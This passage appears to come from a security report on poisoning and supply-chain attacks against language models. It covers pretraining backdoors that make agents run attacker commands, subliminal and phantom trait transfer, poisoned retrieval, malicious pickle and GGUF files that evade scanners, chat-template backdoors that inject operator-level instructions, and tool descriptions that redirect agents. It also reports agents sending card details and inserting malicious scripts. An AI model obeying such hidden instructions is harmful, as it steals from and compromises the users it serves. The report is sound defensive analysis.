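Graf and colleagues took the figure of 250 from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier experiments had usually given the attacker a fixed percentage of the training data. Developers train larger models on more data, so under that assumption the attacker's work grows with the model. If *T* is the number of training tokens, *p* the poisoned share and *L* the average length of a poisoned document, the attacker needs

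*N* = *p* × *T* / *L* documents.

The poisoned documents in this study averaged 1,680 tokens. If they had to make up 0.1% of the training data, an attacker would need about 7,000 of them for a dataset of 12 billion tokens and about 155,000 for one of 260 billion. Souly and colleagues tested whether the number of poisoned documents has to grow in proportion to the training data.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per weight, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models in total.

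The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and compared the results' perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. An increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded.

The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the backdoor worked about as well in both. Larger models generally learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution.

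If this holds more widely, larger datasets help the attacker. An attacker would need to plant the same number of documents but would have more places to plant them, and the developer would have more text to check.

Gibberish is a convenient behaviour to test because researchers can measure it as soon as pretraining ends. It is also about the simplest thing a backdoor can do, and it gains an attacker little beyond making a model useless on certain inputs. Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor in a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights, making it switch from English to German. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

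Researchers also found that the number of poisoned examples needed in fine-tuning did not grow in proportion to the dataset. When they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to answer in German after a trigger, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples produced a success rate above 80%, whether the whole set contained 1,000 examples or 100,000. An attacker cannot reach most fine-tuning data by posting on the web, but developers buy some of it from contractors, and intruders have already breached one contractor, Mercor.

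The study did not test whether its gibberish backdoor would survive realistic post-training. The German backdoor mostly did not survive a rough imitation of such training. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, training on 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and similar training brought it close to zero in the 6.9-billion-weight model. But this training directly contradicted the planted behaviour, and a developer who didn't know about the backdoor would choose such examples only by luck.

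### A backdoor that runs commands

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more harmful behaviour and put their models through full post-training. They trained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, each on the same 100 billion tokens of web text. Poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the tokens. They then used clean post-training to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer, through example answers, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The poisoning was meant to make the agent respond to the trigger by running a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and starts it. The attacker could replace that program at any time without changing the model again.

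One trigger was a string of rare characters, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads, such as a web page. The other was any file path that contained a certain company's name. People at that company would supply this trigger themselves in ordinary requests, and it worked equally well with paths that had not appeared in the poisoned documents.

The researchers also compared two kinds of poisoned document. The first kind imitated a conversation in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the malicious command. The second kind, which included changelogs and forum answers, stated in ordinary prose that the command belongs with the trigger. After post-training, the 4-billion-weight model poisoned with conversations ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 3.2% of requests with the file-path trigger, compared with 92.7% for the model poisoned with prose. Hu and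 colleagues suggest that a model learns the prose as a fact about the world, which later training on conversations doesn't correct. The prose is also harder to filter out because it has no unusual format.

The next table gives the final results for the prose documents, averaged over three training runs. A request counts under "any of 32" if the agent produced the malicious command in at least one of 32 separate tries.

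| Model size (weights) | File-path trigger, one try | File-path trigger, any of 32 | Rare trigger, one try | Rare trigger, any of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the 92.7% figure, arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for an attacker who wants to get into a company somewhere. For one request from one user, the risk is the one-try figure of 50.9%, which ranged from 37.2% to 61.8% across training runs.

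The two measures together also show that successes were concentrated in a minority of requests or training runs. If every request with the rare trigger had the same 1.8% chance of success on each try, the chance of at least one success in 32 tries would be 1 − 0.982³², or about 44%. The observed figure was 10.5%. An attacker with the rare trigger therefore can't make up for a low success rate simply by repeating the same request.

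Tests on clean inputs did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned one. On requests without a trigger, the finished agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of tries. The attack often looked weak straight after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the format of a conversation with an agent. Clean post-training taught it that format and so made the attack more effective. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the any-of-32 rate rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after training on example answers.

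### Comparing the two studies

The table converts "250 documents" and "0.1%" into tokens to make them easier to compare. Hu and colleagues' documents were short, probably about 200 tokens each, judging by the totals for their smaller runs.

| Experiment | Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | Share of training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 13 billion weights | 250 | 420,000 | 0.00016% | Gibberish after the trigger, tested before post-training |
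| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion weights, file-path trigger | 250 | About 50,000 | 0.00005% | 0% in any of 32 tries, after post-training |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion weights, rare trigger | 2,500 | About 500,000 | 0.0005% | 0.07% in one try, 1.4% in any of 32, after post-training |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion weights, file-path trigger | About 500,000 | About 100 million | 0.1% | 50.9% in one try, 92.7% in any of 32, after post-training |

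The strong result for agents took about 240 times as many poisoned tokens as the gibberish backdoor, and about 600 times the share of the data. The command backdoor barely worked with roughly the same number of poisoned tokens as Souly and colleagues used. The failure with 250 documents doesn't contradict the earlier study, because those documents held only about an eighth as much text and the behaviour was harder to train and had to survive post-training. But it does mean that 250 shouldn't be cited as the number of documents needed to hijack an agent.

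Hu and colleagues' results don't settle whether the number of poisoned documents or their percentage of the training data matters for this kind of backdoor. All the models in their main experiment trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so neither the number nor the percentage changed as the models got larger. A few extra runs varied the amount of data. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, a model with 1.7 billion weights trained on 40 billion tokens scored 20.8% when a success in any of 32 tries counted, while a model with 4 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens scored 0.8%. If only the number mattered, the two results should be similar. However, these were single runs, and results varied widely between runs even with identical settings.

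The most worrying pattern in the study is that vulnerability grows with model size, and Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. This assumes that a trend across three small models continues for models many times larger. It also depends on how much poison a larger dataset would need. If an attack needs a fixed percentage of the data, poisoning 0.1% of a hypothetical 10-trillion-token dataset would take 10 billion tokens, or about 50 million documents of this length. If it needs a fixed number of documents, 500,000 would be enough. Even then, at the survival rate Graf and colleagues found for comments, an attacker would have to try almost 400 million web pages.

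Hu and colleagues also added their documents directly to a dataset that had already been filtered, so they did not test whether the filters would catch them. They did not include mid-training, an extra stage on high-quality data that many developers now add before post-training. A frontier developer's post-training is much longer than theirs, and could gradually remove the backdoor or make the agent better at using it.

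In another study, Graf and colleagues found the opposite effect of size. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on data that was 0.1% poisoned with praise for one company over its rival. Before post-training, the poison shifted preferences by about 19 points in both the smallest and largest models. After post-training on clean example conversations, 7.4 points of the shift remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. A mild preference is very different from a fixed command, and the two studies' model sizes barely overlap, but larger models do not retain every kind of poison more strongly.

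### Data written by other models

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that such text can pass on a trait it never mentions, an effect they named subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They delete any answer that contains anything except numbers, and fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student then often names cats when asked for its favourite animal.

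The explanation that Cloud and colleagues proposed depends on the teacher and student starting from the same base model. Suppose the base model has weights *w* and the teacher has weights *w* + *d*, where *d* is the small change that makes it love cats. Let *J* describe how the model's outputs on some input respond to small changes in its weights. On that input, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by roughly *Jd*. If the student takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction *J*ᵀ*Jd*, and

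*d* · (*J*ᵀ*Jd*) = |*Jd*|²,

which can't be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher or stays level, even if the input has nothing to do with cats. A student with a different starting point gets no such guarantee, because the same change in its weights would mean something else. In line with this, a Qwen model trained on numbers from OpenAI's GPT-4o acquired almost none of the preference.

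*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports thousands of experiments with small models and finds that transfer through number data does not strictly require a shared base model. Some transfer occurred between models that shared neither their starting weights nor the order of their training data, but it was usually much weaker. When teacher and student were copies of the same model, the student's preference exceeded that of every control model in 97% of runs, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points in those runs. With different starting weights and data order, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

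The effect is also unreliable. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports meaningful transfer in only one of four models when the teacher got its preference from a prompt. Nief and colleagues found that the effect depended on the instructions placed before each conversation. One student model chose wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the instructions matched those used in training, 19.9% when they named a different assistant and 12.9% when there were none. In their experiments, the effect appeared when they trained adapters but not when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find it when they trained all the weights, so the results may differ because of the models and settings used.

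Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) built a sturdier attack in *Phantom Transfer*. Instead of number lists, their teacher model wrote short answers to 52,000 everyday requests while instructed to favour a particular person, country or religion. The researchers then removed every answer that matched a long list of related words or that an AI judge found at all suspicious. The remaining data looked like a set for teaching a model to be brief.

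The preference for Ronald Reagan passed between unrelated families of models. After training on answers from Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B favoured him in 96% of test answers and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in 74%, but Gemma 4 in only 6%. None of the three favoured him after training on clean data. Eleven defences applied to the training data failed to stop the attack consistently, including one in which another model rewrote every answer and one that used a judge given an exact description of the attack. Audits of the finished models sometimes detected that something was wrong, but they were less effective when a password activated the preference.

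In these experiments, the percentage of poisoned examples mattered more than the number. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples was as effective as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. This conflicts with Souly and colleagues' results for fine-tuning, perhaps because a faint bias spread over thousands of answers works differently from a trigger with one fixed response. The main tests of the bias attack used only poisoned data, so the attack suits a dishonest supplier of a whole dataset better than a stranger posting on the web. A supplier can also pass on a trait unintentionally if its own model has a preference that nobody has noticed, and the buyer would have the same difficulty finding it.

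### Poisoned retrieval collections

The retailer's assistant may also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question and gives them to the model along with the question. An attacker who can add passages to the collection can change the answers without training the model.

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an attacker could corrupt a model's answers by adding passages to the collection it searches. For each targeted question, the researchers wrote a few passages that had to rank above the genuine ones in the search and lead the model to give the attacker's answer. Adding five passages per question to collections of millions produced the wrong answer about 90% of the time. The size of the collection gave little protection because the model reads only the few highest-ranked passages.

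The attacker has to predict each question, though, and write new passages for it. Poisoned passages are also easier to find and remove than a backdoor in a model's weights. An operator who gets a strange answer can look at the passages behind it and delete the bad ones, which corrects the next answer.

### The Pravda dispute

The best-known claim that someone has poisoned the training data of real chatbots concerns the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The sites attract few human readers, which led some researchers to suspect that they are aimed at AI systems. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that the network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false claims the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated the claims in about 33% of their answers.

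Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed this interpretation in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They put a different set of questions to four chatbots and found that 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, usually with a warning that the source was doubtful. The references appeared mostly where reliable sources had published little, a gap the researchers call a data void. When a chatbot searches for an obscure claim in such a gap, it finds almost nothing except the sites that invented the claim, and uses those.

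The two percentages measure different things. NewsGuard started with the network's own claims, where the sites were most likely to have an effect, so its 33% doesn't estimate how often chatbots mislead people in general. The reply used a small set of questions and can't rule out a larger effect on other questions. Its explanation is also consistent with deliberate manipulation, since a propagandist can choose obscure topics because nobody else has written about them.

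Neither study shows that the network has changed any model's weights. A chatbot that cites a web page has usually just retrieved it, and would stop citing it if the search engine dropped the site. To show that training was responsible, researchers would need to ask the same questions with web search switched off, and ideally compare models trained before and after the articles appeared. The data void is the better-supported explanation for the citations, and the effect on training is unknown.

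### The search for real cases

Carlini and colleagues looked for split-view poisoning that had already happened. They searched two datasets for domains that had new owners and now served different images. They found one such domain in Conceptual Captions, the smaller dataset, and its new owner was showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, they checked several thousand of the domains with altered images and found nothing malicious.

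Neither the search in Conceptual Captions nor the later poisoning studies described here found a deployed language model that an outsider had corrupted through its training data. Their failure to find one is weak evidence of safety. The search worked because the researchers had kept the original pictures, and it would have missed attacks that didn't involve buying a domain. Outsiders can't repeat it for most commercial language models because the developers don't publish the training data.

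## Malicious files on model-sharing sites, 2023 to 2026

Malicious uploads to model hubs turn up regularly, unlike poisoned training data. Most attackers put harmful code in the model file, publish under a trusted name, or alter the text and code that surround the weights, but leave the weights themselves unchanged. A detector that inspects only weights would miss these attacks.

### Code that runs when a model loads

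Python programs often save data with a standard module called pickle, and PyTorch's usual file format relies on it. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding saved objects, and some instructions call functions named in the file. In an ordinary model file, these calls rebuild arrays of weights, but a malicious file can call a function that runs commands on the computer with the permissions of the user who loads it.

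Hugging Face checks uploads with Picklescan, a tool that looks for functions on a list of dangerous ones. ReversingLabs, a security firm, considers such lists a basic measure that cannot keep up with new threats. Checkmarx, another security firm, found functions that could run code but were missing from the list.

In February 2025, Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* described two models ReversingLabs had found that exposed a further weakness in Picklescan. Whoever made them had damaged the pickle data just after the malicious instructions. Picklescan stopped with an error at the damaged part and reported no dangerous function. Python runs the instructions in order, so it would already have run the malicious ones before reaching the damage. They opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets someone elsewhere type commands on the victim's machine.

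Both models seem to have been on the hub for more than eight months. They did not imitate any popular model, and PyTorch's standard loading function could not open them because of their unusual compression, so ReversingLabs thought they were probably trials of a new method. JFrog, another security firm, had earlier found similar models that showed signs of having been uploaded by researchers. But JFrog pointed out that researchers' demonstrations are usually harmless, whereas these models opened a working reverse shell. Hugging Face removed the two models and improved Picklescan.

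*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (Ali, 2026) describes a March 2026 upload that posed as a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. It contained no real weights, only a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file that opened a reverse shell. It had 108 downloads in three days, while Hugging Face's scanners either reported no issue or had not yet run. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes another malicious upload, found in May, that Hugging Face had flagged as unsafe but still allowed anyone to download. Both uploads had "test" in their names, so they may have been experiments too.

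Since January 2025, PyTorch has by default refused to call functions outside an approved list when it loads a file, though users can switch this protection off. Hugging Face's safetensors format goes further, because its files hold a description of each array of numbers and then the numbers, with no instructions for the loader to carry out. The security researcher Düzgün (2026) notes in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the loader also rejects any file that the declared arrays do not fill exactly, so an attacker cannot hide a program after the weights. The format does not protect against a backdoor in the weights themselves. An attacker can also alter chat templates and scripts as easily as before, because they come as separate files in the same download.

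### Misleading names

Model hubs list each model under the name of the account that published it, and many people judge a download by that name. In 2023 Mithril Security, a French company, tested this trust in an experiment called PoisonGPT. It edited the weights of GPT-J, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, so that the model gave Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon but answered most other questions normally. The company then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under EleutherAI's name with one letter missing. People would have downloaded it because they mistook the account for EleutherAI's.

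An attacker can also impersonate an employer. *Practicalities of Malicious Models* (5stars217, 2024) described creating an organisation account in a company's name and letting the company's engineers join, believing it was official. The attacker could then read and alter every model the engineers uploaded. 5stars217 considered misleading accounts a more serious problem than malicious files, because a hub holds so many files that most will never be run.

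Even a correctly spelt name can become unsafe. Suppose the retailer's software fetches its base model by name from a small company's account. If the company deletes the account, Hugging Face makes the name available again, and anyone can register it and upload a different model under the old title. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), from Unit 42, the research group of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, describes this risk. If the company only deleted its account, the retailer would notice that its downloads had stopped working. But if the company transferred its models to a new owner before deleting the account, Hugging Face would redirect requests from the old name to the new one, and the downloads would keep working. If an attacker then registered the old name, the redirection would end and the retailer would receive the attacker's model.

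Saraf and Balassiano tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services whose catalogues include models from Hugging Face. Both still offered models whose original accounts no longer existed. They registered some of the abandoned names, uploaded models containing a reverse shell, and gained access to the environments that ran them. Google's environment was a container with limited access, but on Microsoft's service they obtained the permissions of the deployed model's server, which could provide a way into a customer's cloud account. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models by names anyone could claim.

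The weakness resembles dependency confusion, but involves models instead of packages. Google now scans its catalogue daily for models whose accounts have disappeared and blocks their deployment. Users can protect themselves by requesting an exact version of a model, identified by a code computed from its contents, instead of the latest version under a name. They can also keep their own checked copy.

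### The false privacy filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. A copy soon appeared on Hugging Face under an account called Open-OSS. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), a report by the security firm HiddenLayer, found that the copy's description was almost identical to OpenAI's but told users to run a script included in the download. On Windows, the script fetched and installed a program that stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and other private data. On Linux and macOS, the attack failed silently. The script got its commands from a public text-sharing site, so the attackers could change what it installed without changing the repository.

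Downloading the files did no harm unless the user ran the script. The attackers relied on users' habit of following a model's setup instructions, so a safe format for the weights would not have stopped the attack.

The repository became the hub's top trending model, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer concluded that these figures were "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names in one of two patterns typical of automatically generated accounts. Inflated figures could still help the attackers by moving the model up the rankings and making it look safe. HiddenLayer also found six repositories with a nearly identical script, uploaded under another account in late April.

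Others then repeated the inflated figure as a measure of harm. Fadilpašić wrote in *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* that criminals had distributed the program to more than 240,000 computers. HiddenLayer's evidence does not support that claim, and nobody has published a count of the people who ran the script.

### Instructions hidden in a chat template

People who run language models on their own computers often download them as GGUF files, each of which holds compressed weights, settings and a chat template. Fogel, Hofman and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million such files on Hugging Face in April 2026 (*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, 2026). The companies that train models often publish only the full-size weights, and volunteers make the compressed versions that most people use. An attacker can therefore download a popular model, change its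 template and upload the result as one more version.

The template runs before every reply. It normally labels each message as coming from the user, the model or the operator, whose instructions the model gives most weight. Because it can contain conditions, it can also check what the user wrote and add text accordingly. Let *T* be the honest template, *m* the conversation and *h* a hidden instruction. The altered template *T*′ produces

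*T*′(*m*) = *h* followed by *T*(*m*), if the user's latest message contains the trigger,

*T*′(*m*) = *T*(*m*), otherwise.

The altered template adds an instruction only when the trigger is present. The instruction appears to come from the operator, and the user sees only the normal chat window. Filters on the user's messages do not catch the instruction because it is never in those messages. Without the trigger, the model receives exactly the same text as it would from the unaltered template, so ordinary tests cannot reveal the change.

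A security flaw found in 2024 allowed templates to run harmful code in one popular program, whose developers fixed it by restricting what templates can do. Hidden instructions use only the conditions and text that every template engine has to support, so they don't need such code.

In *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, published for the security firm Pillar Security in July 2025, Fogel demonstrated the method on a small Microsoft model. The altered template added a malicious script whenever a user asked for a web page. Fogel also showed that Hugging Face's website displayed the template from only the first file in a repository, even though a repository may contain several versions of a model. An attacker could put a clean template in that file and an altered one in the version that most people download.

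### Tests on 18 models

Pillar and Fujitsu then tested the method on 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. Fogel and colleagues asked each model 500 factual questions with the unaltered and altered templates, with and without the trigger, and took one answer each time. The hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy fell from 89.6% to 14.8% when the altered template was used with the trigger. In the other conditions, average accuracy stayed within about 2 percentage points of the original.

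Another hidden instruction told the models to include the attacker's web address in their answers. The models did so about 90% of the time when the address was visible, 81% when it was in a hidden comment and 67% when they had to encode it, again with one try per question. Fogel (2026), in *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation*, gives a success rate above 90%, which overstates the results for hidden and encoded addresses. Results were similar for three models tested in four programs for running them, as expected, since each program passes the model the same altered text.

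These experiments mostly measured how well models follow instructions, since a model told by its operator to give wrong answers would probably do so without any backdoor. More importantly, they showed that a stranger who alters a template can give instructions with the operator's authority. *BadTemplate* (2026) applies the same idea to models that classify text, placing the attacker's rule among the operator's instructions.

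The consequences are more serious when the model can take actions. Fogel and colleagues gave a shopping agent an altered template that responded to words on payment pages. In all four trials that reached such a page, the agent sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. In another test, a programming agent received an ordinary request to prepare a web application for release and added a malicious script to it in all five trials. These tests were small, but the researchers also ran larger ones on two standard collections of agent tasks.

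On AgentDojo, one of those collections, the attack had one try per task. It succeeded on 60.9% of triggered tasks with a Mistral model, 68.9% with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and 19.2% with Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, the rate was at most 0.8%. Qwen3-8B often concentrated on the user's task or ran out of space while reasoning, so its lower rate is not evidence that it recognised the attack. The effect was much smaller on the other collection, where GPT-OSS-20B used the attacker's tool in 33.5% of triggered runs and 17.2% of clean ones. One defence reduced the Mistral model's rate there from 83.0% to 36.2%, but the agent then completed none of its ordinary tasks.

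### Who should check a template

Pillar reported the problem in June 2025 to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, a program for running models at home. LM Studio replied that users are responsible for reviewing models and choosing trusted ones. Hugging Face considered it an issue with how its website displays templates, not a vulnerability, and planned no immediate change. Fogel and colleagues reported in 2026 that neither company had committed to a fix. They also uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face, whose scanners did not flag them. The scanners look for viruses and unsafe code, so they do not detect a template that contains only ordinary conditions and text.

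LM Studio's position has some merit. A template is readable text, so a careful user can compare it with the one the original developer published, which is impossible with a backdoor in the weights. Companies also change templates for good reasons, such as adding their own safety rules, and a hub cannot easily judge every change. But when the companies replied, users had no convenient way to review the template they were downloading, because Hugging Face could display a different one and LM Studio's search page displayed none.

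Fogel and colleagues suggest that hubs search for templates that go through the messages, check for particular words from the user, and add an instruction. An attacker who knew the rule could disguise these steps, but even a simple search would have caught the altered models in their experiment.

In *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson describes a search for real cases, done for the data-analysis software company Splunk, among about 157,000 GGUF models listed on Hugging Face in January 2026. After merging duplicates, Hodgkinson examined roughly 50 distinct templates and found nothing malicious. Fogel had counted about 2,600 models with distinct templates in the same month, so the Splunk survey must have used a looser test for duplicates. Such a test could miss an attack, because a malicious change may add fewer than ten lines to a template of several hundred. The survey also read only about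 the first 20 megabytes of each file, enough for the template but not for anything hidden after the weights.

### An altered wrapper around a clean model

Many applications also have a wrapper, a piece of code that prepares the user's question and processes the model's answer before the user sees it. In August 2026, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, paired an unmodified model with a malicious wrapper and a matching settings file. The wrapper changes the answer only if

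(keyed hash of a hidden marker = first value in the settings) **and** (hash of the wrapper's code = second value in the settings).

A hash is a kind of checksum, and a keyed hash also depends on a secret key. The codes in the settings file look meaningless and the wrapper seems to run an integrity check, so a reviewer has to consider both files together to recognise the hidden condition. If someone else changes the wrapper's code, the second test fails and the malicious behaviour disappears.

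Arif and colleagues tested the method with 15 language and image models. The choice of model hardly matters because the wrapper changes the answer after the model has produced it. The attack is less practical than those on templates because the secret key must be on the victim's machine while the application runs. To put it there, an attacker must already have some access to the system or persuade the operator to add it. The retailer would also be running the attacker's wrapper as ordinary code, which could do harm without such an elaborate condition. The experiment is more useful as a warning to reviewers who check files one at a time.

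### The five repositories of November 2026

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for the security project Malspark. The scan found five malicious ones, all offering GGUF models advertised as uncensored. By the next day they had 2,428 downloads in total.

An account called Mir2k uploaded two malicious GGUF model files. Programs that run GGUF models read only the parts of the file listed in its index. The attackers had added a Windows program after the last listed part, so the models still worked normally. The hidden program could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes, take pictures with the webcam and mine cryptocurrency while the computer was idle. Mir2k had also created 12 empty repositories named after models that people expected to be released soon.

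The attackers uploaded the two models on 22 and 24 November with clean templates, then replaced the templates on 26 November. *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* (黃, 2026), a Hong Kong news report, describes the original files as completely clean, but Düzgün found that they contained the Windows program from the start and that only the instruction exposing users to it came later. MITRE's term "rug pull" therefore fits only the change of template.

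The new template contained an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command. To be infected, a user had to copy the command and run it on a Windows computer; loading the model or chatting with it was not enough. The command then extracted the hidden program from the model file and started it. Users might run such a command because people who run models at home often ask them for commands and paste the answers into a terminal.

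The other three repositories, from an account called timdedid, targeted agents. If a user's message contained a common two-word phrase, the template added a false system instruction to download a script and run it in a hidden window. The attack could work only if the user had connected the model to an agent that could run commands, the model followed the instruction, and the agent's software allowed the command. If the agent asked for approval before each command, the user could have stopped the attack. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

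ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on the files. In one file, the attackers had compressed the Windows program, which removed the patterns that scanners recognise. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that, according to Hugging Face's documentation, the site's virus scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes. A model with 9 billion weights exceeds that limit even at 4 bits per weight, when it takes up about 4.5 gigabytes.

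By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories and downloads had reached 2,807, according to 黃. Disabling the repositories did not remove the copies on people's computers. KIberblick found one of the files still available that day on Ollama, another model-sharing site, where it had 173 downloads. Its checksum matched the one Düzgün had published.

### What the scans count

Published counts differ widely. The Next Web (2026) reported that Protect AI, a company that scans models for Hugging Face, had identified about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of more than four million models. That is about 1.3% of models, or more than 8,000 times the share that Düzgün found to be malicious. Both figures can be right, because a warning means only that a file matched a scanner's rule, which a harmless pickle file may well do. Düzgün confirmed what each of the five repositories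 did, but searched only for suspicious templates and data hidden in GGUF files, so that total would not include malicious pickle files or backdoors in weights.

*Canary*, another survey of chat templates, reports 24 malicious ones in 185,000 models and no false positives. Its definition of malicious includes templates that suppress content or respond differently to particular words, even if they install nothing, so some may reflect a publisher's undisclosed preferences rather than preparations for theft. Splunk's earlier survey found no malicious templates, which is consistent with the November discovery because the attackers uploaded their files ten months after that survey.

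Some malicious pages on model hubs contain no usable model. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (2026) reports that JFrog found at least 3,501 malicious Hugging Face Spaces, which normally host model demonstrations, and 201 model repositories that were bait or empty. The Spaces sent people looking for game cheats to a site that tricked them into installing password-stealing malware. This was criminal use of a model hub, but the attack did not require any AI system to depend on the pages, so it falls outside the definition of a supply chain attack on AI.

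| Source | What it counted | Figure | Why it does not measure harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Next Web, on Protect AI | Warnings from scanners | About 352,000, in 51,700 models | A warning may concern an honest file |
| *Canary* | Templates it classed as malicious | 24 in 185,000 models | The definition includes hidden changes of any kind |
| Hodgkinson | Malicious templates in January 2026 | None in about 157,000 models | It covers templates only, before the known attacks |
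| Düzgün | Malicious GGUF repositories in November 2026 | 5 among 3.27 million repositories | Harm required a further step by a user or an agent |
| HiddenLayer | Downloads of the false privacy filter | About 244,000 | Attackers probably inflated the figure |
| TechRadar, on JFrog | Bait pages | 3,501 Spaces and 201 model repositories | A page may have had no visitors |

Several of these figures come from companies that sell scanners or related services, including Protect AI, HiddenLayer, JFrog and Pillar. Their commercial interest is a reason to check the size of their claims, but not to doubt that the files existed. Hugging Face removed the fake privacy filter after its own review, and KIberblick independently matched one of the November files. Counts are more likely to be exaggerated in headlines. Düzgün's title refers to more than 2,400 "victims", but Düzgün explains in the text that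 downloads are not people and that the number affected could be lower.

The number of infected machines in the November case is unknown. Mir2k's two models account for 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads, and an unknown share of those 1,946 came before the attackers changed the template. If all 1,946 had carried the new template and 1 in 100 had led someone to run the command (a made-up rate for illustration), the attack would have infected about 19 computers.

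## Tools, instructions and intermediaries used by AI agents, 2025 to 2026

The chat templates that targeted agents in November 2026 could do harm only if the agent could run commands. Many agents can, and they depend on suppliers that a plain chatbot does not need. An agent may connect to tool servers, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic published in 2024. These servers are programs that let it send email or search a database. It may also use skills, which are downloadable packages of written instructions, often with scripts, for particular jobs. A coding agent also reads instruction files, which set out a project's rules for building and testing code. An agent's requests may reach the model through a relay (or router), a service that passes messages between customers and AI companies.

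### How a description becomes an instruction

When the retailer connects its refund assistant to an MCP server, the assistant's software requests a list of the server's tools. The server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and the inputs it expects. The software copies these into the text that the model reads, along with the operator's instructions and the customer's message. The model compares the customer's message with the descriptions, chooses a tool and fills in the inputs. The software then sends the call to the server and adds the result to the text.

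A tool's description has to influence the model, because the model uses it to decide when to call the tool. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Securing the AI Agent*, a report from a Tencent security laboratory, that the model treats the description as trusted context. The model cannot reliably distinguish a sentence that explains the tool from one that gives an order. For example, the description of a courier's tool for checking delivery prices could also tell the agent to include the customer's last order in every query. A model that obeys would send order details to the courier each time, while the customer would see only a delivery price.

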